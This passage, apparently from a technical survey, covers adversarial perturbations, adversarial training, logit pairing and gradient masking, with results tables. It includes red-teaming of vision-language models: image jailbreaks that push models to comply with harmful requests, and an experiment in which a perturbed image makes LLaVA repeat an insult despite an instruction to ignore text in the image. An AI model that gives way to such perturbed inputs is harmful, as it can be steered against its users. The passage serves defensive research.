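Schaeffer and colleagues found even less transfer in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024). They looked for images that would make a model comply with harmful requests, and tested them on more than 40 open models. Images optimised on one model or several together worked on those models but rarely on others, even those with the same vision encoder or language model. The images did transfer between near-copies, such as versions of one model saved at different points in its training.

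Perturbations that make a model describe the wrong picture probably transfer more easily than those that make it obey a harmful request, because the attacker needs to change only the encoder's output. Encoders trained on similar photographs represent a cat in similar ways, and any working vision-language model will describe a cat when it receives those features. To make the model obey a harmful request, the perturbation has to change what the language model does with the features, which depends on how each developer connected the encoder to the language model and trained the two together.

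## Training a model on adversarial examples

The most direct defence against adversarial perturbations is adversarial training, which means computing perturbations during training and teaching the model to classify the perturbed images correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it with FGSM in 2014, and in 2017 Mądry and colleagues gave it the form that most later work builds on.

### The min-max objective

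Ordinary training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss that any allowed perturbation could cause:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right].$$

The inner maximisation is an untargeted white-box attack on the current model. The outer minimisation changes the parameters so that even the worst perturbation causes little loss.

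If the worst loss for an image were close to zero, no perturbation within the budget could change the model's answer. But nobody can compute the worst loss exactly for a large network. PGD, which Mądry and colleagues used, only approximates it, so it can't provide this guarantee.

The outer step is complicated by the fact that the worst perturbation depends on the parameters being updated. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation, shows that the gradient can be computed with the worst perturbation held fixed. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, but the loss of a ReLU network is not smooth everywhere, and PGD may not find the exact maximum. Mądry and colleagues used the gradient anyway, and the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

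### One training step

A single step of adversarial training goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Run $k$ steps of PGD from a random start, with the parameters fixed.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images, still with the correct labels, and update the parameters to lower it.

The program then discards the perturbations, since the updated model has different weaknesses. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of 2/255 and limited the total change to each pixel value to 8/255. They saw no benefit in restarting PGD within a training step, because each image gets a new random start the next time it is used.

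For example, suppose a linear classifier has two inputs with weights (1, 1) and answers "cat" when its score is positive. A picture of a cat has the values (1, 0.1), so the first input is strong evidence for "cat" and the second is weak evidence. An attack that can change each value by up to 0.2 lowers them to (0.8, −0.1), and the score falls from 1.1 to 0.7. A training step on the perturbed picture changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. With a learning rate of 1 and the loss $\log(1 + e^{-\text{score}})$, the new weights are about (1.27, 0.97). Training on the clean picture would have given about (1.25, 1.02). Adversarial training lowers the weight on the weak evidence because the attacker can reverse its sign.

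Each attack step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, and the parameter update needs one more of each. A training step with $k$ attack steps therefore takes roughly $k + 1$ times as much computation as an ordinary one. With seven attack steps, a training run that would have taken a day takes about eight days. The factor is approximate because a program can save some computation by skipping parameter gradients during the attack. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) cites the extra computation as a reason why adversarial training has been hard to scale up.

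### Why a single attack step can fail

Training with FGSM takes only about twice as much computation as ordinary training, and less than training with PGD. However, the network can lower its loss on FGSM examples without becoming robust.

FGSM always moves the full allowed distance, so FGSM training uses only the point at the end of the step. Let $t$ be 0 at the original image and 1 at that point, and suppose that the margin of the correct class along the way is $1 - 8t(1 - t)$. The network classifies both the image and its FGSM example correctly, because the margin is 1 at both ends, but the margin falls to −1 halfway between them. A PGD step a quarter as long as the FGSM step already reaches a margin of −0.5, where the network misclassifies the image. FGSM training does not correct these errors because it includes no points between the two ends.

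Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large budget overfitted to those examples, did poorly on clean images and had no resistance to PGD. This failure is called label leaking because FGSM computes its perturbation from the correct label, and a network can learn to recognise the resulting pattern. With a small budget, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar examples, and FGSM is then a reasonable choice.

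Single-step training can break down suddenly as the perturbation budget grows. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares ten-step PGD training with N-FGSM, which adds random noise before its single step, on CIFAR-100. Adversarial accuracy under AutoAttack was 22.68% for N-FGSM and 23.78% for PGD at a budget of 8/255, 10.30% and 10.93% at 16/255, and 0.00% and 4.13% at 32/255. Adding a penalty designed to prevent the collapse raised N-FGSM's accuracy at 32/255 to 3.46%. None of the networks is much use at that budget, but N-FGSM's complete failure would have been hard to predict from the results at smaller budgets.

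### Mixing clean and adversarial examples

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on both kinds of image, with the objective

$$\alpha L(x, y) + (1 - \alpha) L(x + \delta, y)$$

and $\alpha = 0.5$. On MNIST, this lowered their network's error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. The clean images are there to protect accuracy on ordinary inputs, which suffers if a network sees only perturbed ones.

In principle, the min-max objective doesn't require clean examples. A perturbation of zero is within the budget, so the loss on a clean image can never exceed the worst-case loss, and a network that drove the worst-case loss close to zero would also classify clean images correctly. Real networks don't reach that point. As long as they make many errors under attack, the designer has to decide how much clean accuracy to give up to reduce those errors, and one way is to adjust $\alpha$, which sets the balance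 between the clean and adversarial losses. Mixing in clean examples also reduces computation. If half of each batch stays clean, training with a seven-step attack takes about 4.5 times as much computation as ordinary training, instead of 8 times.

### The price in ordinary accuracy

The wide CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues used reached 95.2% accuracy on clean images after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Small networks lost more accuracy. Some small MNIST networks gave the same answer for every image after PGD training, although they could learn to recognise the digits through ordinary training.

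*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 published robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a related design. The robust networks' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, both with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and by 8.5 on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. Bunzel could find an ordinary network of exactly the same design in only about half the cases. For those, the drops were 7.9, 14.0 and 8.5 points, so the CIFAR-100 figure depends most on the choice of comparison. The averages include networks from as early as 2018, and recent ones lose less accuracy.

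Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis in which Tsipras and colleagues argued that accuracy and robustness inherently conflict, and not only because of poor training. To illustrate, suppose the data has two classes, one strong feature and 10,000 faint ones. The strong feature is either 1 or −1 and matches the correct class 90% of the time. Each faint feature averages 0.04 for one class and −0.04 for the other, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging all the faint features reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01, so a classifier that uses this average is right more than 99.99% of the time.

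An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.08 can shift every faint feature to the values typical of the other class. The average of the faint features then almost always indicates the wrong class, while the strong feature barely changes. After this attack, a member of the first class whose strong feature is correct looks just like a clean member of the second class whose strong feature is wrong. No classifier can get both right, and the first case is nine times as common as the second. Any classifier with 99% accuracy on clean inputs can therefore have at most 9% under attack. A classifier that reaches 90% under attack has to ignore the faint features, which limits it to 90% on clean inputs.

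The proof depends on the strong evidence being wrong 10% of the time. For photographs, people seem to get nearly all they need from features that small perturbations don't change. If so, accurate and robust classifiers exist, and accuracy drops because networks haven't learned to use those features well enough. More data and larger networks should then reduce the drop.

### Little protection outside the training attack

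A network learns to resist the perturbations it was trained on, but that resistance may drop abruptly outside the range used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network on perturbations of up to 0.3, and its accuracy under PGD attack dropped sharply just above that size.

Adversarial training can also make a model worse at handling changes unlike those it was trained on. In *RobustBench*, their collection of robust models, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained ones classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Fog lowers contrast across the whole image, which is very different from moving each pixel value by up to 8/255. They also report that adversarial training helps on average across all the corruptions in the same test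 set, so fog is an unfavourable case.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, found the same pattern with visible changes. They fine-tuned ImageNet classifiers on pictures covered by semi-transparent geometric masks. The classifiers then handled masks of other shapes, sizes and rotations, but not masks in colours they hadn't seen.

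Adversarial training protects better against transfer attacks than against white-box ones. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 86.0% accuracy under PGD perturbations computed on an ordinarily trained copy, almost as much as on clean images. When the perturbations came from a second adversarially trained network, accuracy fell to 64.2%. A tester who used only ordinarily trained surrogates would therefore conclude that the network was almost invulnerable, although a white-box attack lowers its accuracy below 50%.

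### Current standings

RobustBench keeps a public ranking of defended classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It excludes most defences that use randomness or have gradients of zero, because these often hinder the attack without making the model more robust. If someone finds a stronger attack on a listed model, the ranking uses the lower accuracy. The CIFAR-10 results below, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, come from the ranking as of 2 April 2026. In the names of the wide networks, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is a multiple of the basic width.

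| Network | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | none | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| WideResNet-34-10, method of Mądry and colleagues | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2020 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2020 | real images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| PreActResNet-18, 2021 | 100 million synthetic | 87.35% | 58.50% |
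| WideResNet-28-10, 2021 | 100 million synthetic | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2021 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| WideResNet-94-16, 2024 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The last network, by Bartoldson and colleagues, leads the ranking. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also lists it first. A modified version called MeanSparse scored higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but an attack adapted to its design reduced that to 73.10%. The top figures are still only upper bounds on robustness. One network in the ranking has been mathematically proven robust on 32.24% of the test images, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

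For ImageNet, the usual L-infinity budget is 4/255. As of 22 May 2026, the best network in RobustBench, the list published by Croce and colleagues, was a large vision transformer trained with a method called MIMIR, with 78.62% accuracy on clean images and 59.68% under attack. The next network had 59.56% under attack, a difference of six images in a test set of 5,000. An ordinary ResNet-50, a smaller and older design, had 76.52% on clean images and 0.00% under attack. The newest robust models in RobustBench date from 2024, as Bunzel notes, so the ranking may be missing better ones.

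### More data and larger networks

Rows of the table that come from the same study can be compared fairly directly. In the 2020 study, extra images raised the adversarial accuracy of a WideResNet-70-16 by almost 9 points and its clean accuracy by almost 6. In the 2021 study, all three networks trained on the same 100 million synthetic images, and the largest had 7.6 points more adversarial accuracy than the smallest, along with slightly higher clean accuracy.

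Extra data probably helps so much because adversarial training overfits badly. Rice, Wong and Kolter found in 2020 that partway through training, accuracy under attack starts to fall on new images but keeps rising on the training images.

The leading network's clean accuracy is only 1.1 points below that of the ordinary network in the table. This gap understates how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, because the leading network is much larger and was trained on 300 million more images. An ordinary network with the same advantages would probably do better than 94.78%. Bunzel gives the best published clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 99.50%.

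Scaling up may not close the remaining gap in accuracy under attack. According to Zimmerli and colleagues, Bartoldson's team found that adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90% as networks and datasets grow. They attribute this partly to perturbed images that people misread too. Misclassifying those images isn't a fault in the classifier, so 100% may be the wrong target at this perturbation budget. A later paper co-written by Bartoldson calls scaling existing adversarial training methods highly inefficient.

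Zimmerli and colleagues studied whether scale also helps models without adversarial training. They tested 36 pretrained vision models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attack success rate fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data, and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in model size.

The attacks were random changes of colour, contrast and brightness, two kinds of geometric mask, inserted objects, common corruptions such as blur, and artistic versions of the pictures. None of them computed a gradient or kept to a perturbation budget. A normally trained model can do well on all of these and still fail completely under PGD, as the normally trained networks in RobustBench do under AutoAttack. The results therefore measure tolerance of visible changes and don't show that scale protects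 against adversarial perturbations.

The effect of data is also uncertain, because the larger models in the study usually had larger training sets. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, a tenfold increase in data reduced attack success by only 0.46 points, while a tenfold increase in model size reduced it by 12.5 points. The quality of the data seems to matter more than the amount. DINOv2-G, trained on 142 million selected images, had the lowest attack success, at 10.3%, lower than models trained on billions of web images.

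### Robust image encoders and longer reasoning

Vision-language models inherit the weaknesses of their image encoders, so adversarial training of the encoder can protect the whole system. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of the open model LLaVA-v1.5. The first has an ordinary CLIP encoder. The second, FARE, has an encoder fine-tuned on perturbed ImageNet pictures without labels, with a perturbation budget of 2/255. The third, Delta2, was trained adversarially throughout, both when the encoder learned to match web images to text and when the full model learned to follow instructions, with a budget of 8/255.

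Under attack, the average scores on two captioning and two question-answering tests were 1.0 for the ordinary version, 20.1 for FARE and 61.5 for Delta2. FARE fine-tunes an existing encoder, while Delta2 trains everything adversarially from the start. Fine-tuning takes much less compute, but it gave only about a third of the benefit on these tests.

McDonald and colleagues wanted to know whether doing more computation when answering can also make a model more resistant to attacks. Zaremba and colleagues had reported in 2025 that longer reasoning helped OpenAI's reasoning models resist many text attacks, but helped much less with perturbed images. On a set of images made to fool Google's Bard, the attack success rate against the model o1-v fell only from 46% to 39%. McDonald and colleagues suspected that reasoning can't help much if the encoder has already misrepresented the image.

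To test this, they wrote an insult on a picture and tried to make each LLaVA model repeat it, using PGD with a budget of 16/255. In half the runs, the prompt also told the model to ignore any text in the image. They measured the loss on the attacker's chosen reply, where a higher loss means the model is less likely to give it. After 300 steps, Delta2's loss was 12.4 without the instruction and 21.1 with it, while FARE's hardly differed, at 7.0 without it and 7.2 with it. The ordinary model gave the attacker's reply even with the instruction.

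Each result is an average of two runs, and the loss doesn't translate directly into a success rate. The attack may also have been weaker than it sounds, because McDonald and colleagues give its step size as 0.1, which is larger than the whole budget of 0.063 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

They found a similar pattern in InternVL 3.5, a vision-language model trained to reason before it answers. More reasoning added little robustness with the original image encoder, but a significant amount after they fine-tuned the encoder adversarially. In one example, the original model was shown a perturbed picture of a weevil, stated in its reasoning that the insect's characteristic snout was absent, and answered wrongly. The model with the robust encoder mentioned the snout 28 times in its reasoning. The test images came from a fixed set made to fool another model, so the result doesn't show how well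 the improved model would resist perturbations optimised against it.

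## Logit pairing: the objectives and the claimed results

Adversarial training teaches a network to give a perturbed image its correct label. Logit pairing adds a penalty for giving two inputs different logits. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) reported that this penalty raised accuracy under white-box attack on ImageNet from 3.9% to 27.9%, far above any earlier defence. But when Engstrom and colleagues soon afterwards tried a stronger attack on a released model, they found almost no robustness.

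For two inputs $x$ and $x'$, the penalty is

$$\lambda\,\|Z(x) - Z(x')\|_2^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much it counts against the ordinary loss. Kannan and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the pair, then a related penalty that needs only one input.

### Pairing an image with its adversarial version

In adversarial logit pairing, $x'$ is the adversarial example computed from $x$. For a batch of $m$ images, the network minimises

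$$J + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \|Z(x_i) - Z(x_i + \delta_i)\|_2^2,$$

where $J$ is the loss of adversarial training on both the clean and the perturbed images. Kannan and colleagues included clean images because this worked better for them than the min-max objective alone. They computed the perturbations with PGD.

Kannan and colleagues justify the penalty by saying that adversarial training leaves out some information. Suppose an attack changes a picture of a cat so that the network classifies it as a dog. Adversarial training then teaches the network to classify the perturbed picture as a cat, but not that the picture is more like the original than like any other cat. Pairing supplies this information. They hoped that the network would then base its logits on meaningful features, such as the position of the ears, and ignore whatever the perturbation had added.

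Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) note in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen proposed a penalty similar to logit pairing in 2017, but for shifts in the kind of data a model receives rather than for small bounded perturbations.

Suppose that the logits for "cat", "dog" and "fox" are (4, 1, 0) on a clean picture of a cat and (2, 3, 0) on its adversarial version. The network gives "cat" a probability of 0.94 on the clean picture, but on the perturbed one it gives "dog" a probability of 0.71. The squared difference is

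$$(4-2)^2 + (1-3)^2 + (0-0)^2 = 8.$$

Training can lower the penalty by moving the two sets of logits towards each other. If they met halfway, at (3, 2, 0), the penalty would be zero and the network would classify both pictures as a cat, with a probability of 0.71. It would classify the perturbed picture correctly, but be less confident about the clean one than before.

Adding the same constant to every adversarial logit can also change the penalty, even though it leaves the probabilities the same. Adding 5, for example, gives (7, 8, 5) and raises the squared difference to $9 + 49 + 25 = 83$. Training therefore also pushes the two sets of logits towards the same average.

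Kannan and colleagues compared pairing with a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is unaffected by such shifts. Pairing did better on MNIST across several settings. They suggest that removing the shift may help training, or that the gradient of the KL divergence may become too small to be useful, but they report no test that would distinguish between these explanations.

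### Pairing random images, and squeezing

Clean logit pairing began as a control experiment. Kannan and colleagues wanted to know how much of the benefit came from the penalty itself and how much from matching each image with its own adversarial version. They therefore trained a network on clean images only and paired those images at random:

$$J_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\,\frac{2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m/2} \|Z(x_i) - Z(x_{i+m/2})\|_2^2.$$

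Networks trained with this penalty reached high accuracy under attack on MNIST and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The result surprised the researchers. Two random images usually belong to different classes, so the penalty pushes, for example, the logits for a 3 towards the logits for a 7, which one would expect to do harm or have no effect.

Kannan and colleagues guessed that the penalty was making the logits smaller and so discouraging overconfidence. To test this, they dropped the pairs and penalised the size of each image's logits directly, which they called logit squeezing. With the squared L2 norm, the objective is

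$$J_{\text{clean}} + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \|Z(x_i)\|_2^2.$$

A short calculation shows why the two penalties are so similar. Let $z_k$ and $z'_k$ be the logits for class $k$ on two images drawn independently from the same data. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(z_k - z'_k)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}[z_k^2] + \mathbb{E}[z_k'^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[z_k]\,\mathbb{E}[z'_k] = 2\left(\mathbb{E}[z_k^2] - \mathbb{E}[z_k]^2\right) = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(z_k).$$

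Adding up the classes gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Z(x) - Z(x')\|_2^2 = 2\sum_k \mathrm{Var}(z_k).$$

Clean pairing therefore penalises twice the total variance of the logits. Squeezing penalises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Z(x)\|_2^2 = \sum_k \mathrm{Var}(z_k) + \sum_k \mathbb{E}[z_k]^2,$$

which is the same variance plus a term for the average logits. If every class has about the same average logit, the network can bring that average to zero by subtracting a constant from all its logits, which doesn't change any probability. The extra term then disappears, and clean pairing with weight $\lambda$ has the same effect as squeezing with weight $2\lambda$.

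For example, suppose there are three equally common classes, and the network always gives the correct class a logit of 6 and the others 0. Two random images belong to different classes two thirds of the time, and when they do, the squared difference between their logits is 72, so the average penalty is 48. If the network halves its logits, the penalty falls to 12. The probability of the correct class falls only from 0.995 to 0.91, and the predicted class stays the same for every image.

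The example also raises a doubt about squeezing. Halving every logit doesn't change the network's answer on any input, including adversarial examples, so smaller logits alone don't protect it. Squeezing can make a network more robust only if the penalty also leads training to move the boundaries between classes. Otherwise, a higher score under attack is only a sign of gradient masking.

### Adversarial pairing also shrinks the logits

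The same effect occurs when an image is paired with its adversarial version. In the worked example, halving both sets of logits gives (2, 0.5, 0) and (1, 1.5, 0). The penalty falls from 8 to 2, although the network still classifies the perturbed cat as a dog. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (Summers and Dinneen, 2019) argued that much of the benefit of adversarial pairing comes from shrinking the logits in this way.

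They point out that the penalty raises the correct class's logit on the adversarial example and lowers it on the clean image. Adversarial training already raises the adversarial logit, through a loss that is typically about ten times as large as the pairing penalty. Adding pairing therefore mainly lowers the clean logit, which makes the network less confident on clean images.

Summers and Dinneen checked this on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network. Pairing reduced the variance of the logits on clean test images from 8.31 to 4.02. Adding squeezing to ordinary adversarial training, without pairing, gave slightly more than half the improvement that pairing gave. Adding squeezing to a network already trained with pairing lowered its accuracy under attack at every strength they tried, probably because the logits had become too small.

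Matching each image with its own adversarial version could account for the rest of the improvement, almost half, so the original explanation may still be partly right. However, Summers and Dinneen measured the improvement as accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack, so their experiment can't establish that either part of it is true robustness.

### Results on digits

Kannan and colleagues compared their penalties with adversarial training on a mixture of clean and PGD examples. On MNIST, the attack had a budget of 0.3 and took 40 steps of 0.01 from one random start. On SVHN, it had a budget of 12/255 and took 10 steps of 3/255. For the black-box test on MNIST, they computed the perturbations on a separately trained copy of the network.

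| Dataset | Training | White-box accuracy | Black-box accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Adversarial training | 93.2% | 96.0% | 98.5% |
| MNIST | Adversarial logit pairing | 96.4% | 97.5% | 98.8% |
| MNIST | Logit squeezing | 86.4% | 96.8% | 99.0% |
| SVHN | Adversarial training | 44.4% | 55.4% | 96.9% |
| SVHN | Adversarial logit pairing | 46.9% | 56.2% | 96.2% |
| SVHN | Clean logit pairing | 39.1% | 55.8% | 95.5% |

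Adversarial pairing led by only 3.2 and 2.5 points in the two white-box tests. Differences of this size can depend on the attack's settings. In tests by Mądry and colleagues, extra PGD steps and restarts lowered an MNIST network's accuracy by more than pairing raised accuracy here.

The exact penalty weight, $\lambda$, mattered little. On MNIST, any $\lambda$ between about 0.2 and 1 improved accuracy under attack. On SVHN, most values from 0.5 to 1 worked, while values above 2 gave roughly the same result as adversarial training without pairing.

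The results for squeezing and clean pairing were more surprising because these networks were trained without adversarial examples. The best results did depend on adding Gaussian noise to the training images. On MNIST, the noise alone raised accuracy under PGD from nearly zero to about 25%, and adding squeezing raised it to 86.4%.

Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing were attractive mainly because they add little computation. Adversarial training with the 40-step MNIST attack takes roughly 40 times as long as ordinary training, whereas these two methods only need some arithmetic on logits that the network has already computed, of which there are ten per digit image. Kannan and colleagues hoped that "essentially free" defences would be more widely adopted.

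### Results on ImageNet

Two earlier defences for ImageNet classifiers relied mainly on one-step attacks during training. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) found that adversarial training made a network resist one-step attacks. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr and colleagues, 2017) improved resistance to transfer attacks by computing some of the adversarial training examples on other, fixed networks. Neither defence withstood a white-box attack with many steps.

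Kannan and colleagues tested whether adversarial training with PGD would work at this scale. They trained Inception v3 on 53 workers, each with one graphics processor. Fifty workers contributed gradients to each update and three were spares. Each worker handled 32 images at a time, so one update used 1,600 images. Training took about six days. The workers had to update the network synchronously, because when each worked at its own pace, the gradients were out of date by the time they arrived and training converged poorly.

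In both training and testing, every attack targeted either a random class or the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. Kannan and colleagues chose targeted attacks because they did not regard confusion between very similar classes as meaningful. Their tests included one-step attacks, the basic iterative method and PGD, with budgets of up to 16/255 and at most 10 steps of up to 2/255 each. They report the lowest accuracy under any of these attacks. Top-5 accuracy is how often the correct class is among the five to which the network gives the highest probabilities.

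| Training | White-box, top-1 | White-box, top-5 | Black-box, top-1 | Black-box, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.7% | 4.4% | not given | not given |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 1.3% | 6.5% | 47.1% | 74.3% |
| Kurakin and colleagues | 1.5% | 5.5% | not given | not given |
| PGD on mixed batches | 3.9% | 10.3% | 36.5% | 62.3% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 27.9% | 55.4% | 46.7% | 74.0% |

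The gain from 1.5% to 27.9% that Kannan and colleagues report in their abstract comes from two changes. Training with PGD instead of the earlier methods added 2.4 points, and pairing added the other 24, about eight times its gain on MNIST. Clean accuracy was 72%, compared with 78% for the ordinary Inception v3 in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*.

A second network, ResNet-101, reached 30.2% accuracy under white-box attack with pairing. Kannan and colleagues also trained this network with two methods that discourage overconfidence and need less computation. Label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others, gave 1.6%. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, gave 0.1%. Label smoothing did far better on CIFAR-10, where Summers and Dinneen trained a network with the right amount of smoothing and no adversarial examples. It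 classified more than 40% of images correctly under ten-step PGD.

The ImageNet tests used few attack steps, which was a weakness. Ten steps of 2/255 can move a pixel value by at most 20/255, but a budget of 16/255 in each direction spans 32/255. A PGD run that started near one edge of that range could not reach the other, even if the most damaging perturbation was there. The attacks reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 0.7%, but that doesn't show that they were strong enough to test a defended network.

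Kannan and colleagues acknowledged that someone might develop attacks against their method, and that they had no proof its true robustness was close to the measured figure. They also wrote that such defences were not yet good enough to secure a real system.

### A transfer attack from the paired network

Ensemble adversarial training was the leading defence against black-box attacks on ImageNet, and according to Kannan and colleagues, all of the top ten defence teams in a 2017 competition used it. Its reported accuracy of 66.6% was the lowest under any of 20 attacks, all transferred from networks that had played no part in the training.

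Kannan and colleagues attacked this defence using a network trained with adversarial logit pairing as the surrogate. Their most effective attack, the basic iterative method aimed at a random class, reduced accuracy from 66.6% to 47.1%.

Kannan and colleagues think the attack was so effective because the surrogate, unlike those in the earlier test, was trained on multi-step adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues also found that perturbations from an adversarially trained surrogate did much more damage than those from an ordinary one. Single-step adversarial training seems to have the opposite effect. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, networks trained that way were worse surrogates than ordinary ones, even for attacks on undefended networks. Kannan and colleagues give no figure for a surrogate trained with PGD but without pairing, so it isn't clear whether pairing made the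 attack any stronger.

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* concluded that its defence had drawn level with ensemble adversarial training against black-box attacks. The paper's table gives an accuracy of 46.7% for logit pairing, but its discussion gives 47.1%, which is the table's figure for ensemble adversarial training. This is probably a copying error, and the two defences are practically tied either way. The drop in ensemble adversarial training's accuracy from 66.6% to 47.1% is the more reliable result, because it doesn't depend on whether logit pairing makes a network robust. A perturbation that fools a defended network proves that the network is vulnerable, whichever model was used to produce the perturbation.

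## What stronger attacks showed about logit pairing

Kannan and colleagues released their evaluation code and some trained networks, so other researchers could repeat the test with a stronger attack. Within months, Engstrom and colleagues raised the number of PGD steps in that code from the default of 20 to 100, and accuracy fell sharply. They also wrote their own PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps on a released ImageNet network, with the original budget of 16/255. When the attack targeted a random class for each image, the network output that class for 98.6% of images and classified 0.6% correctly, while an untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

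An ordinary network also had an accuracy of roughly zero at this budget. The attack needed more steps to succeed against the network with logit pairing, but it succeeded almost as often.

Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result in private correspondence, but said that their published figures came from different networks, which they had not released. The 27.9% in their abstract, for instance, was for an Inception v3 network, while Engstrom and colleagues attacked a residual network. Mosbach and colleagues add that the attacked network was trained on clean examples with the pairing penalty, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended combining the penalty with adversarial training. The 0.6% therefore shows that the released network wasn't robust, but it doesn't measure the robustness of the network that scored 27.9%. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues advised researchers to release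 the exact model they had evaluated, because comparisons with a substitute may be inexact. Goodfellow and Kurakin, two of the three inventors of logit pairing, co-wrote that advice.

### Two objections to the training objective

Engstrom and colleagues also compared logit pairing with the min-max objective, which trains a network only on the worst perturbation of each image. Their first objection was that logit pairing also lowers the loss on clean images, which makes it a different optimisation problem.

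They also objected that Kannan and colleagues used targeted attacks during training. The min-max objective requires an untargeted attack, and a targeted one can miss a smaller change that leads to some other wrong class.

### How a penalty can hide adversarial examples

To see why the attack needed so many steps, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images as the height of a surface. They changed each image by varying amounts in two directions, one given by the sign of the gradient and the other by a random choice of +1 or −1 for every pixel value. Around some images, the network with logit pairing had a bumpier surface than an ordinary network, and its loss was lower close to the image. A gradient attack climbs this surface, so it can stop on a small bump even if the loss is much higher elsewhere within the budget.

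The pairing penalty can reward such a surface, because it compares an image with the perturbed copy the training attack found, which may not be the worst one. Suppose the margin of the correct class is 3 at the image and falls steadily to −1 at the edge of the budget. PGD follows the slope to the edge, where the network is wrong, and the penalty is large. Training can remove the penalty by keeping the margin at 3 all the way to the edge, which makes the network robust.

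But training can also remove it by making the margin rise from 3 to 3.5 near the image before it falls to −1. An attack that starts close to the image and takes small steps then returns to the image, where the margin is lower than at nearby points. The logits don't change, so the penalty is zero, even though the model still gives a wrong answer at the edge. An attack that starts at a random point beyond the rise would find that wrong answer. Such starting points are common in this example, but they can be extremely rare for an image with thousands of values.

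This is gradient masking, but here the gradient exists and leads the attack to the wrong place, whereas in defensive distillation the computed gradient was often exactly zero. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* distinguishes networks whose gradients become misleading during training from defences designed in a way that guarantees useless gradients. It coined the term "obfuscated gradients" for the second group. A defence can obfuscate gradients by including a step that has no useful derivative, by adding randomness, or by chaining so many computations that the gradient explodes or vanishes. Of nine defences accepted at the ICLR conference in 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without proving it, seven relied on one of these effects. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

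Adversarial training has the same loophole if its attack is weak, as happens in networks trained with FGSM. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that when inventors combined their defences with adversarial training, the result was often less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training no longer found adversarial examples reliably.

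Mosbach and colleagues also found bumpy loss surfaces in networks trained with clean logit pairing and logit squeezing. The loophole can't explain these surfaces, since neither method uses an attack during training.

### Larger steps and thousands of restarts

Kannan and colleagues had not released any networks trained with clean logit pairing or logit squeezing, so Mosbach and colleagues trained their own. They searched for the most damaging combination of step size and number of steps, then repeated the attack from many random starts. On MNIST, the default attack took 40 steps of 0.01 from one start, and the strongest took 200 steps of about 0.2 from each of 10,000 starts. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the default took 10 steps of 2/255 from one start, and the strongest took 400 steps of 4/255 from each of 100 starts. The perturbation budget was 0.3 on MNIST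 and 16/255 on the other two datasets. They tested each network on 1,000 images.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Default attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clean logit pairing | 98.8% | 62.4% | 4.1% |
| MNIST | Logit squeezing | 98.8% | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean logit pairing | 73.9% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
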